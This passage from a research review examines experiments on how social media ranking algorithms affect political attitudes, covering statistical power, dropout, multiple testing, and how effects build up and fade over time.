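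Access to public data has been unreliable. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. Some platforms have refused requests on the grounds that the research was not exclusively about "systemic risks" in the EU, the purpose for which the law grants access. Platforms also decide which types of post, account and historical record to include, so the data researchers receive can differ from what ordinary users see, which is a serious problem for research on exposure.

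Access to data also varies between platforms. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) reports that Bluesky's data is open to anyone, while TikTok requires an application. X charges researchers for data unless they qualify for free access under the EU's Digital Services Act.

The most useful non-public data for field experiments would be a record of when a platform changed its ranking and what each change did. Researchers could use it to check whether a control condition had shifted, as it did on Facebook in 2020. But *Puppets or partners?* notes that the new rules do not specify which categories of data platforms must provide, and researchers may not know enough about a company's systems to ask for the right records.

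Article 40 also covers only access to data. It does not require a platform to randomly assign users to different feeds, so researchers running an experiment still need the company's cooperation, a setting that users can change, a browser extension or an open platform.

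## Measuring attitudes and detecting small effects

Researchers usually use survey questions to measure how a change to people's feeds affected their attitudes. Whether they find an effect can depend on which questions they ask and how many people answer. Most effects in this field are so small that an experiment with a thousand participants would probably be too small to detect them.

### What different outcomes measure

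A feeling thermometer can register small changes because people can give any number from 0 to 100. But it is hard to say what a rise from 30 to 32 in someone's rating of the other party means in practice. Questions about social distance are closer to daily life. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* asked people how comfortable they were having friends from each party, on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they were 1.49 points more comfortable with friends from their own party, and the new rankings narrowed that gap by 0.065 points.

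Neither this change nor the 1.5-degree change on the thermometers was significant at the 5% level, but the change in the index combining them was. Averaging several answers cancels out some of the random error in each, so researchers can use an index to detect an effect they would miss by analyzing each question separately. They can also choose among different formulas for combining the answers. The team registered its index in advance without specifying the exact formula, although it then followed a standard method.

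An index can also hide where a change occurred. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on affected whether people endorsed criticisms of the Trump investigations, and the effect was larger for criticisms that fewer people in the control group endorsed. Gauthier and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect was concentrated among loyal Trump supporters, which an average score would not have shown.

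Donations and votes affect politics more directly than attitudes do, but people can change their opinions without acting on them. Chmel and colleagues used voter records as well as surveys, and found no effect on registration, turnout or attendance at protests. Turnout in 2024 was the second highest since the 1960s, so few people may have been left to mobilise. Vote choice is harder to verify because ballots are secret, so researchers have to rely on what participants report.

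### Why issue views moved on X but party feelings did not

The X experiment found no effect on partisanship and affective polarization, and low precision does not explain this result. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.03 SD, much narrower than the interval of 0.04 to 0.21 SD for views on policy and current news. If partisanship and affective polarization had moved as much as those views, the researchers would almost certainly have detected it.

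The two estimates cover different people, however. The polarization index includes only 3,337 participants, roughly the number of Democrats and Republicans in the sample, because Independents have no party of their own to compare with the other side. Democrats made up 68% of this group, yet the change in issue views seemed to come from Republicans and Independents. If the algorithm had shifted party feelings by 0.12 SD among Republicans and not at all among Democrats, the average shift would have been about 0.04 SD, close to the edge of the interval. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a general change in party feelings than against a change among the people whose issue views changed.

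Recommended content may also affect some attitudes and not others. Someone who sees more posts about inflation may rank it as a higher priority without thinking any worse of Democrats. Posts that attack the other party, the kind Piccardi and colleagues targeted, are more relevant to how people feel about the parties.

### How small an effect an experiment can find

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that an experiment would usually find. For two groups of *n₁* and *n₂* people and an 80% chance of success, it is approximately:

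minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) SD

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect due to chance. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. For 80% of estimates to be significant, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero.

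Among the X users who began on the chronological feed, the two groups had 626 and 580 people:

2.8 × √(1/626 + 1/580) ≈ 0.16 SD

This is larger than the 0.12 SD that Gauthier and colleagues found. However, they adjusted for background characteristics, which removed some of the differences between people that were unrelated to the feed. Their reported interval implies a standard error of about 0.043 after adjustment, which lowers the minimum detectable effect to 0.12 SD. The experiment was therefore just large enough to detect the effect it found, although the researchers made no formal power calculation beforehand and their budget set the sample size. If the true effect had been 0.06 SD, they would have had less than a 30% chance of detecting it.

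Rearranging the formula gives the number of people needed. For the 0.027 SD effect in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*:

people per group = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.027)² ≈ 21,500

Asking the same question before and after the treatment greatly reduces the number of people needed, because researchers can adjust for each person's starting point. If the two answers have a correlation of *r*, the study needs only (1 − r²) times as many people. A correlation of 0.8 cuts the requirement to about 7,700 per group, and 0.9 cuts it to about 4,100. The adjustment works very well for feelings about parties because they are stable. On X, adjusting for earlier answers and other characteristics reduced the standard error for partisanship and polarization from roughly 0.07 to 0.02.

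The challenge's effect may also be larger than 0.027 SD when measured against the SD of the whole index. Participants' answers became 0.025 units warmer towards the other party and 0.028 units cooler towards their own, where one unit is the SD of a single survey question. Those changes average 0.0265, which almost matches the published effect, so the team apparently did not rescale the finished index. People differ less on an average of several questions than on any single one, so the effect would probably be above 0.04 SD after rescaling, as it is for the thermometer gap alone. About 8,900 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.042 SD without baseline measures.

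### Why small experiments tend to exaggerate

A significant result from an experiment with too few people can overstate the effect, because only large estimates reach significance. In the challenge, the standard errors for individual ranking rules were at least 0.017, so an estimate had to be about 0.033 or more to be significant. If all five rules had the same true effect of 0.027, between one and two of them would, on average, reach significance by luck, with estimates that were too high. Two rules did reach significance, with estimates of 0.042 and 0.044, but this is little reason to think they work better than the other three.

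Calculations made before an experiment can also overestimate its chance of detecting an effect. Piccardi and colleagues ran a pilot with 70 people and concluded that their planned samples would give them a 95% chance of detecting changes of 2 to 2.5 degrees on the thermometer. But the intervals they reported imply standard errors of 1.0 and 1.2 degrees for the survey after the experiment. With errors that large, the chance of detecting a true change of 2 degrees from reducing hostile posts was only about 50%. If the true change were 1 degree, any statistically significant estimate would be at least about twice as large as the true change.

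### What a null result can exclude

A non-significant result is compatible with no effect, but it may be equally compatible with an important one. The confidence interval shows which effects remain plausible. On X, the interval for party feelings excludes a change of 0.1 SD but not a reduction of 0.027 SD, so it does not contradict *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

An equivalence test makes this reasoning explicit:

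1. The researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter, preferably before they see the results.
2. They test whether the true effect is smaller than that in both directions.
3. If the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those limits, they conclude that any effect is too small to matter.

Switching X's algorithm off moved issue views by 0.017 SD, with a 90% interval of about −0.02 to 0.054. If the smallest effect that matters is 0.1 SD, the interval excludes effects that large. If it is 0.05 SD, the interval narrowly fails to exclude them. Calling the result "no effect" therefore depends partly on a political judgement about how large an effect must be to matter.

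People can disagree about whether an effect is small. In *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier account of the experiments on an imitation of YouTube, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) describe the largest effects compatible with their data as quite modest. But the upper limit in one of the studies would mean moving 16% of conservatives one step on every gun-control question in one evening, and most campaigns would be very pleased with that.

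The same researchers had trouble recruiting enough participants, so they raised the payment from $1.50 to $2 and dropped a quota meant to balance political views. They warn that effects smaller than those they could detect may be difficult ever to identify under controlled conditions.

### People who drop out

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but dropout can undo this. In the experiment on X, 21.9% of people assigned to the chronological feed and 21.7% of those assigned to the algorithmic feed dropped out. Each group included both people who had to switch feeds and people who did not, and the switchers dropped out slightly more often, so the similar overall rates don't establish that the groups stayed comparable.

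Lee bounds, a method named after the economist David Lee, show how much such a difference could matter. On X, 79.1% of the people who kept their feed stayed in the study, against 77.3% of those who switched:

1. The surplus in the group that kept its feed is (79.1 − 77.3) ÷ 79.1 ≈ 2.3%.
2. The researchers remove the 2.3% of that group with the most conservative answers and recalculate the effect.
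3. They put those people back, remove the 2.3% with the most liberal answers and calculate the effect again.

The two results give the highest and lowest possible average effects for people who would have stayed in the study under either assignment. This assumes that having to switch made some people leave but kept nobody in the study who would otherwise have left. If answers follow a bell curve, each removal moves the group's average by about 0.055 SD, so an effect of 0.12 SD becomes a range of about 0.07 to 0.18 SD, before allowing for chance. Gauthier and colleagues calculated bounds from participants' actual answers and concluded that dropout did not meaningfully affect their findings.

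Smaller effects are more vulnerable to bias from dropout. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, only 3,739 of 9,386 participants answered the final survey. The team found no sign that treatment changed the share answering a later survey, but the data were still compatible with a difference of up to 2.7 percentage points. In the worst case, a difference that large could shift an unadjusted average by about 0.1 SD, several times the reported effect. This is unlikely, because it assumes that all the extra respondents in one group gave the most extreme answers, and adjusting for baseline measures would narrow the range of possible bias. Still, finding no difference in dropout provides less protection against this bias for an effect of 0.027 SD than for one of 0.12 SD.

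### People who never really start

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the challenge's sample includes only the 9,386 who kept it installed for at least a week and completed at least one survey. Selecting participants by their behaviour can bias an experiment if the treatment affects that behaviour. The week-long requirement avoided this problem because the extension left everyone's ranking unchanged for at least the first 14 days, so people who uninstalled it in the first week could not have been reacting to a new ranking. The result was also almost the same when the team required two days (−0.027 SD) or two weeks (−0.025 SD) instead.

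Piccardi and colleagues took a greater risk by excluding people who had loaded their feed fewer than ten times during the ten-day study, when the treatment covered the last seven days. If hostile posts had driven some people off X, this rule could have removed different kinds of people from the treatment and control groups. The researchers tested for differences in who dropped out and found none, but such tests can miss small differences.

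### Participants who guess the purpose

People who guess what researchers hope to find may change their answers to help, which is called a demand effect. It biases a comparison only if the treatment and control groups react differently. Re-ranking experiments are less prone to this bias because participants cannot easily tell which group they are in. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* told everyone it recruited that the researchers were trying to improve their experience of social media. Both groups read the same message, so it would not by itself create a difference between them.

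Participants in the X experiment knew which feed they were using and that the study was about X's feed, but not what the researchers expected to find. Some may have guessed that the algorithm was supposed to make them more conservative and answered accordingly. If so, those who had to switch it off should have given more liberal answers, but switching it off had no such effect. Those who switched it on also followed more conservative accounts, which is hard to explain as an attempt to please the researchers.

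### Many outcomes, many chances

If a study tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% threshold and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* registered ten main outcomes, so its threshold would fall to 0.005. The decline in user experience, with a p-value of about 0.002, would pass, but the polarization result, at about 0.02, would not. The evidence that the new rankings made social media less pleasant is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization.

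This correction may be too strict, because four of the five rules were designed specifically to reduce polarization, so the team had good reason to treat polarization as the main test. The shift in issue views on X depends less on whether the correction is applied, since its p-value of 0.004 would remain significant after the same correction for all seven of that experiment's combined measures.

The researchers who built the imitation of YouTube used a more elaborate method. They grouped their outcomes into four families: behaviour on the platform, trust in the media, policy attitudes and affective polarization. They then asked three questions in order, continuing only when the previous answer was yes:

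1. Did any version of the treatment affect this family of outcomes?
2. Did this particular comparison, in this group of participants, show an effect?
3. Did this specific outcome change?

At each stage, the researchers tightened the significance threshold to account for earlier selection. This method limits the expected share of false findings without holding every outcome to the strictest threshold.

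### Who agrees to take part

Recruiting people to install software and answer surveys for months is difficult. More than 255,000 people started the challenge's screening survey, and 3.7% of them ended up in the sample. Recruitment cost over $400,000, and more than 80% of that was spent on finding people rather than paying them for surveys. The team thinks it essentially saturated the consumer research industry for several weeks. Many people may have uninstalled the extension because they did not understand when they would be paid.

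The people who remain are unusual in ways that differ between studies. In the challenge, 62% of participants identified with or leaned towards the Democrats, and Piccardi and colleagues' sample was 66% Democratic. Participants in the X experiment were about 50 years old on average, while Chmel and colleagues accepted nobody over 45. This does not bias the comparison between randomly assigned groups, but it limits what the results imply for other people. Researchers can give more weight to underrepresented ages or parties, but weighting does not help much with unmeasured traits, such as willingness to let academics record one's feed, or with the absence of people who use social media only on a phone.

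### The main experiments compared

The table reports effects in standard deviations where possible, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The conversion for Piccardi and colleagues assumes a standard deviation of 25 degrees.

| Experiment and treatment | Duration | Participants | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues: bot with opposing views, Twitter | 1 month | 1,652 | Policy positions | Republicans 0.11 SD more conservative; no clear change among Democrats |
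| Levy: offers of opposing rather than like-minded news, Facebook | About 2 months | About 17,600 | Affective polarization | 0.03 SD lower |
| Guess and colleagues: chronological feed, Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | About 23,000 and 21,000 | Policy disagreement and affective polarization | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues: fewer like-minded sources, Facebook | 3 months | 23,377 | Eight political outcomes | Effects of 0.12 SD or more ruled out |
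| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm on, X | 7 weeks | 1,206 | Policy and news views | 0.12 SD more conservative (0.04 to 0.21) |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm off, X | 7 weeks | 3,759 | Policy and news views | 0.02 SD more conservative (−0.03 to 0.06) |
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts, X | 1 week | 727 | Warmth towards the other party | 0.08 SD warmer (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Piccardi and colleagues: more hostile posts, X | 1 week | 529 | Warmth towards the other party | 0.10 SD colder (0.01 to 0.19) |
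| *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*: five new ranking rules | 3 to 4 months | 9,386 | Affective polarization | 0.027 SD lower (0.003 to 0.051) |
| Chmel and colleagues: quizzes on political creators, compared with no treatment | 5 months | About 1,090 | Combined political attitudes, votes and donations | 0.10 SD more liberal (0.02 to 0.18) |
| Liu and colleagues: slanted video suggestions | One session | 6,044 | Policy attitudes | Largest significant shift 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale; most not significant |

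The experiments that report effects of around 0.1 SD all had fewer than 2,000 people in the relevant comparison, while those with more than 9,000 found smaller effects or none. Small experiments reach statistical significance only when their estimates are large, so this pattern suggests that the larger estimates are somewhat exaggerated. But the large experiments also tested different treatments and mostly measured feelings toward parties rather than positions on issues.

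### Are the effects large enough to matter?

If opinions follow a bell curve and the public is evenly divided on a question, a shift of 0.12 SD moves about 5% of people from one side to the other. The changes measured on X were about that size. For example, positive views of Zelensky fell by about 7 percentage points. A five-point change in opinion on a war or an immigration law would be politically important. Chmel and colleagues argue that the effects of following creators are larger than those of traditional campaign outreach and partisan media.

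A counterargument is that the people in these studies received an unusually strong treatment. Chmel and colleagues' main participants were paid to learn about their creators and reported watching dozens of the creators' videos, while a campaign's leaflet or phone call takes a few minutes. The effect found on X applies to active users who had chosen the chronological feed. For affective polarization, a shift of 0.027 SD would move only about 1% of people across the middle of the scale.

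The effect on issue views would matter if it extended to most users, while the effects on party feelings look too small to change politics much by themselves. We can infer little about elections from either, because a shift of one percentage point can decide the result. In an evenly divided electorate, one point is 0.02 SD, and detecting it without baseline measures would take about 39,000 people per group. Under the same assumptions, Chmel and colleagues' comparison of political creators with the control group could reliably detect only shifts of about nine points or more. Asking people beforehand how they intend to vote would make smaller shifts easier to detect, but an effect large enough to swing a close election could still be too small for most of these experiments to find.

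## Short-run and long-run effects

The longest of the main experiments measured attitudes about five months after it began, but many people have used Facebook, YouTube or X for more than a decade. A small effect after seven weeks could be the start of a large one, or it could already be as large as it will ever get. Which of these is true depends on four separate questions:

- How does an effect build up while the exposure continues?
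- How much of it remains after the exposure ends?
- How far has earlier exposure already changed the people who take part?
- Do users and recommenders settle into a new pattern, so that the exposure itself changes?

An experiment with a single survey at the end gives one point on the build-up curve and no direct answer to the other questions.

### A model of build-up and decay

A simple equation shows how much the answers matter. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data:

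next week's attitude = ρ × this week's attitude + β × this week's exposure

"Attitude" here means how far a person has moved from where they would have been without the exposure. ρ (rho) is the share of that movement that survives from one week to the next, and β is what a week of exposure adds. If β is 1 point and ρ is 0.9, the person has moved 1 point after one week, 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 points after two and 2.71 after three. Each week's net gain is smaller because there is more to lose, and growth stops when the weekly loss equals the weekly gain. That happens at β ÷ (1 − ρ), which is 10 points in this example. After *T* weeks, the person has covered part of the distance:

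share of the long-run effect reached = 1 − ρᵀ

If the exposure then stops, half of the effect fades in about six and a half weeks when ρ is 0.9, and in about eight months when ρ is 0.98. The table applies the formula to the lengths of some of the experiments.

| Length of exposure | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week (re-ranking hostile posts on X) | 10% | 2% |
| 7 weeks (switching feeds on X) | 52% | 13% |
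| 13 weeks (the Meta experiments on feeds) | 75% | 23% |
| 26 weeks | 94% | 41% |
| 2 years | almost 100% | 88% |

The long-run effect implied by a short trial depends heavily on how much of the effect persists from week to week. Switching on X's algorithm moved views on policy and current news by 0.12 SD in seven weeks. If 90% of the effect persists each week, that was 52% of the long-run effect, and the full effect would be 0.23 SD. If 98% persists, it was only 13%, and the full effect would be 0.91 SD, enough to move nearly a third of an evenly divided public from one side of a question to the other.

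An effect of 0.91 SD is hard to believe. If the algorithm's influence kept growing for years, its long-standing users should be well to the right of people who had used it for only seven weeks. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, the two groups gave similar answers. That comparison was not randomised, so it is only weak evidence against a large cumulative effect.

Effects on behaviour can grow over time. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describe a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora that varied how many audio adverts people heard. The adverts reduced listening, and listeners' estimated sensitivity to them was three times what a one-month trial would have found. If the 21-month figure is close to the full effect, the model gives a weekly ρ of about 0.91 for listening habits. Political attitudes may change faster or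 slower than listening habits. In Chmel and colleagues' experiment, the estimated effect of political creators was slightly larger in January than in October, but the estimates are too uncertain to show how quickly the effect was growing.

### Follows that outlast the algorithm

In this model, slowly fading opinions alone can't explain the on/off asymmetry on X. However slowly opinions fade, switching the algorithm on for a newcomer would have an equal and opposite effect to switching it off for a long-standing user who has already reached the long-run effect. With ρ at 0.98, seven weeks would add 13% of the long-run effect for the newcomer and remove 13% of it for the long-standing user.

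The symmetry breaks if some of the exposure continues after the algorithm has gone. Suppose that a share *k* of it survives because people still follow accounts that the algorithm recommended. The long-standing user then drifts towards a new level, *k* times the old one, and never returns to zero:

effect of switching off = −(1 − *k*) × effect of switching on

The experiment did not measure *k*, the share of the algorithm's persuasive power that the new follows preserved. If switching the algorithm on moves attitudes by 0.12 SD, switching it off would move them back by 0.12 SD when *k* is 0, 0.06 SD when *k* is 0.5 and 0.012 SD when *k* is 0.9. On X, the confidence interval for switching off excludes a move back of more than about 0.03 SD, so *k* would have to be at least 0.75. If the true effect of switching on was 0.04 SD, the bottom of its confidence interval, a *k* of 0.25 would be enough.

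Opinions could also form faster than they fade, which a model with a single ρ leaves out. Someone might form a view of a new criminal case from the first posts they see about it and then stop paying attention. Removing the algorithm would not change that view, even if the person had never followed a new account.

Either process would make it hard to learn about the effects of years of exposure by removing a feature such as algorithmic ranking. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed still showed posts from friends, Pages and groups that earlier recommendations may have helped people find. According to Iyer, Guess and colleagues suggested that three months might be too short for effects on polarization to appear. But a longer trial of the same kind would not have solved the problem if much of the earlier exposure continued through those friends, Pages and groups.

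### Why the long-run effect may be smaller

The model assumes that a week of exposure persuades as much in the twentieth week as in the first, but new kinds of content may persuade less as people get used to them. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and each week's exposure adds only 80% as much as the week before. The total effect then peaks at about six weeks, and by week 26 it is less than a quarter of its size at week seven. A seven-week trial would measure the effect near its peak, so multiplying the result to predict the effect of years of exposure would greatly overestimate it.

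Opposing messages can also shrink an effect. A post that accuses a senator of corruption may persuade people until the senator replies or a friend disputes it. Participants who see more accusations at the start of a campaign may also see more of the rebuttals later.

The gap can also close because other sources persuade the control group. If a group with an algorithmic feed hears in July that a war is going badly, and everyone else hears the same from television in September, the two groups will differ in August and agree in October, even though nobody's opinion has faded. The algorithm changed when people formed the opinion, and researchers relying on a survey in August would mistake this difference in timing for a lasting difference in opinion.

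Sometimes the long-run effect has the opposite sign to the short-run effect. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe an example from Google's search adverts. Short tests could suggest that more adverts bring in more money, but over several months people who saw many poor adverts became less willing to click on any. Google therefore cut the number of adverts on its mobile pages by about half over two years, and reports that both users and the business benefited.

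*Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) presents a stylised model of the same conflict in recommender systems. Some items ("Chocolate") get a strong immediate response but gradually make users less satisfied with the platform, while others ("Kale") do the reverse. The running total of past exposure follows an equation much like the one above, with each item adding or subtracting a point and older items counting for less. A single item's effect on satisfaction is small and easy to miss, but the combined effect of thousands can be large. The same could be true of political posts, but the model concerns engagement and is not evidence about attitudes.

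### How quickly warmer feelings fade

The best evidence on how effects fade comes from attempts to make people less hostile to the other party. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The treatments included correcting false beliefs about the other party, encouraging conversations with opponents and showing party leaders calling for civility. Their average effect was the 5.4-degree improvement mentioned earlier. Three-quarters of the improvement had gone after a week and nearly all of it after two, according to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025).

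In the model, losing three-quarters of the effect in a week means that ρ is about 0.25. An improvement of 5.4 points would shrink to about 1.4 points after one week and 0.3 after two. Because so little carries over, even weekly doses continued indefinitely would produce an improvement of at most 5.4 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 7.2 points, a third more than a single dose.

Holliday and colleagues tested repetition directly in two new experiments. One gave some of its 3,500 participants several treatments in a single sitting, and the other gave some of its more than 5,000 participants a booster later. Neither produced substantially larger or longer-lasting improvements, which is roughly what we would expect if ρ is low.

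The effects of more intense experiences may last longer. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* reports an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans talked to each other about their perfect day. The conversations reduced polarization by about as much as it had risen over two decades, but the effect disappeared within three months.

These results are a reason for caution about the re-ranking experiments, which measured the same kind of feeling. Piccardi and colleagues found a gain of 2.11 degrees the day after their treatment ended. If it faded at the average rate in Holliday and colleagues' review, about half a degree would remain a week later. At that rate, the benefit would soon disappear if a platform dropped the new ranking rule, but rapid fading after treatment is no reason to expect the benefit to disappear while the rule is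 in use.

Rapid fading also limits the possible benefit. If ρ is 0.25, a week of treatment produces 75% of the long-run effect, so years of re-ranking would add little for the individual user. The larger gains that *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* predicts from changing a whole platform would have to come mainly from other sources, such as politicians and creators changing what they post.

The rate for partisan hostility may not apply to views on policy or current events. Gauthier and colleagues asked people to stay on their assigned feed until they answered the final survey, so the experiment on X cannot show how long its effect on those views lasted.

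### Turning the whole platform off

Some experiments have paid people to leave a platform altogether instead of changing their feeds. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. People who left knew less about the news and had less polarized views on policy, but their feelings towards the parties did not change significantly. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

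*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on a much larger scale as part of the Meta project. The main samples were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who each spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Giving both groups a break made their experiences more alike, which reduced the risk that one group would drop out more often or guess the purpose of the study. The experiment therefore measures the effect of about five extra weeks without the platform.

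Participants could log back in at any time and give up the money. The researchers allowed for this by scoring how fully each person stayed away:

compliance = 1 − (share of days the person used the platform ÷ control group's average share)

Someone who never logged in scores 1, and someone who used the platform as often as the average control participant scores 0. The researchers then estimated the complier effect, here the effect of staying off the platform completely among people who left because of the $150.

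Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mainly online. Leaving Facebook did not significantly change an overall index of political knowledge, although further analysis suggested that people who left knew less general news and may have been less likely to believe misinformation. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced support for Trump, but that result did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. For both platforms, the estimated effects of leaving on affective polarization, disagreement over issues, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy were precise and close to zero.

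The two experiments produced conflicting results on whether leaving Facebook makes views on policy less polarized. The 2020 result deserves more weight because its Facebook sample was more than ten times larger than that of any earlier deactivation experiment. But leaving Facebook may have mattered less in 2020 than in 2018, because people who leave in the last weeks of a presidential campaign still hear about politics everywhere else.

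Neither experiment isolates the effect of the recommender. Deactivation removes the ranking, but it also removes friends' posts, groups, adverts and the habit of checking the site, and people fill the time with something else. Someone who leaves Facebook for TikTok may see more recommended content than before. The 2020 result is still some evidence against a large short-run effect of Facebook's ranking on polarization, because some other part of using Facebook, or whatever people did instead, would have had to offset that effect.

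The results provide much less evidence about the lasting effects of earlier use. Suppose that ten years on Facebook had moved someone's attitudes by 0.5 SD. If ρ is 0.98, five weeks off Facebook would undo less than 10% of that change, or about 0.05 SD. Allcott and colleagues warn that a longer break could have different effects.

The timing of the survey creates another problem if attitudes change quickly. Meta restored the accounts on 4 November, and participants answered the main survey between 4 and 18 November, so people who answered late could have been back on the platform for up to two weeks. If their feelings towards the parties had improved while they were away, and the improvement faded as fast as the effects in Holliday and colleagues' review, most of it would have gone by the time they answered.

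### Do users adjust within three months?

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* argues from industry experience that users adjust to changes in an algorithm over about three months, so its six-month experiment probably measured "equilibrium effects", meaning the effects that remain after users have adjusted. If users adjusted fully to a new ranking within a few months, there would be less need for trials that last for years.

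Their source is a paper by Mladenov and colleagues, which is mainly about training recommender systems to pursue long-term goals. In the introduction, Mladenov and colleagues cite a study by Hohnhold's team for the finding that changes in the quality and number of adverts altered people's tendency to click "over a period of months". They add that more varied recommendations on YouTube led to similarly slow and persistent changes in engagement.

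Hohnhold and colleagues do give three months as the usual length of the treatment in their long-term studies. They also found that people's willingness to click on search adverts approached a new level along an exponential curve, the same shape as in the model above. This is good evidence that clicking habits settle down, and that much of the change can happen within a study of that length. But three months is only how long the experiments ran, and a habit of clicking on adverts is very different from a political attitude.

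Even if behaviour settles within three months, attitudes may keep changing. A person might stop changing what they click on in December but still be influenced by the resulting feed for years. In the model, exposure would then be constant, but with ρ at 0.98 the attitude would move only 23% of the way to its long-run value in 13 weeks.

The trial's six-month length adds little reassurance, because the last survey came well before the end. Its conclusion about affective polarization may still be right, for a reason unrelated to clicks. If changes in feelings towards the other party fade as quickly as Holliday and colleagues found, those feelings also reach their long-run level quickly, and three months is long enough. This argument doesn't apply to slower changes, such as a gradual shift in which accounts people follow.

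### Measuring again after the treatment ends

The cheapest way to learn about persistence is to survey the same people again later, but a useful estimate requires a large sample. Suppose everyone who had switched to X's algorithm went back to the chronological feed, and their new follows had no further influence. After four weeks, the 0.12 SD effect would fall to 0.08 SD if ρ were 0.9, and to 0.11 SD if ρ were 0.98. That difference is smaller than the original estimate's standard error of 0.043 SD, so we could not distinguish between the two values of ρ with a survey of the same size.

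Waiting longer would make the two possible effects easier to distinguish. After 26 weeks, they would be about 0.01 and 0.07 SD. To have an 80% chance of telling them apart, researchers would need about 4,400 people to answer the later survey, compared with 1,206 in the original experiment. This estimate assumes that they know the initial effect exactly, which they don't. They would also have to recruit many more people at the start, because many would drop out over six months.

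Researchers must also control what happens between the surveys. If participants can choose their feeds when the payments stop, some will stay on the algorithm and others will leave it, so the later survey will reflect both fading effects and continued exposure. Hohnhold and colleagues deal with this by adding a "post-period", during which both groups get the same version of the service. Any remaining difference must come from what the groups experienced earlier. On a social media platform, that difference would include the influence of accounts participants began following during the treatment. To separate this influence from lasting changes in opinion, researchers could give some participants a temporary feed that left out those accounts.

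A post-period gives results only after the treatment ends. Hohnhold and colleagues' other design measures the change as it happens. One group gets the new version every day, while in a second experiment a new random set of users gets it each day, for that day only. On any given day, both groups see the same version, but the first has been seeing it for weeks and the second normally sees the old one. The difference between them is therefore the accumulated effect.

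This design could help studies of political feeds. When Piccardi and colleagues asked people in the middle of the feed how they felt, the answers combined an immediate reaction to that day's posts with anything left over from earlier days. Comparing long-term participants with people who had the altered feed for one day would separate the two, but it would require a large pool of users who normally have the old feed, which platforms have but academic teams usually lack.

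### Holding people out for years

Platforms already run some experiments that last for years by withholding a feature from a randomly chosen group of users, called a long-term holdout. Since 2013, Facebook has assigned a small share of new users to see almost no adverts from when they open an account. By 2022, this group made up 0.5% of about 2.9 billion users, or roughly 14.5 million people.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 13,449 people from this ad-free group and 39,717 ordinary users in 13 countries. They offered each person money to give up Facebook for a month, and honoured some of the choices to give people a reason to answer truthfully. The median value people placed on a month of Facebook was $31.95 in the ad-free group and $31.04 among ordinary users. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the survey did not detect that years of adverts had made Facebook less valuable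 to the people still using it.

A holdout from the ranking algorithm, with political questions in the survey, would come closest to answering the question about years of exposure. It would also be precise. For groups of the size that Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed, the formula for the minimum detectable effect gives:

2.8 × √(1/39,717 + 1/13,449) ≈ 0.028 SD

Twitter created a holdout of this kind in 2016, when it introduced its algorithm and kept a random group of users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022) used this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, to measure what the algorithm promoted. It found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the left in six of the seven countries studied. But the study measured the reach of politicians' posts and did not survey users about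 their opinions, so it provided no evidence about the long-run effect on attitudes, even though the holdout was one of the best opportunities to study it.

Long holdouts have their own weakness, because people can leave the platform. Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed people still active in 2022. If adverts had driven away those who disliked them most, the remaining users would be unusually tolerant, and the comparison would understate the harm. A political holdout could be biased in the same way if people who found a chronological feed dull left the platform. Researchers would need to contact everyone originally assigned, including those who had closed their accounts, or at least check whether the same share of each group had stayed.

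A result after nine years would also combine the effects of every version of the algorithm used during that time. Someone judging a platform's past influence needs this combined effect, but it could be out of date for a regulator deciding what to do about the current algorithm.

### Starting with new users

Researchers could avoid the problem of earlier exposure on the same platform by randomly giving new users an algorithmic or a chronological feed, as suggested earlier for X. If they surveyed these users before they saw a feed and again at intervals over several years, they could track how any effect builds up from the start. If they later moved a random half of each group to the other feed, they could also compare the effects of switching the algorithm on and off among people who had never chosen between the two feeds.

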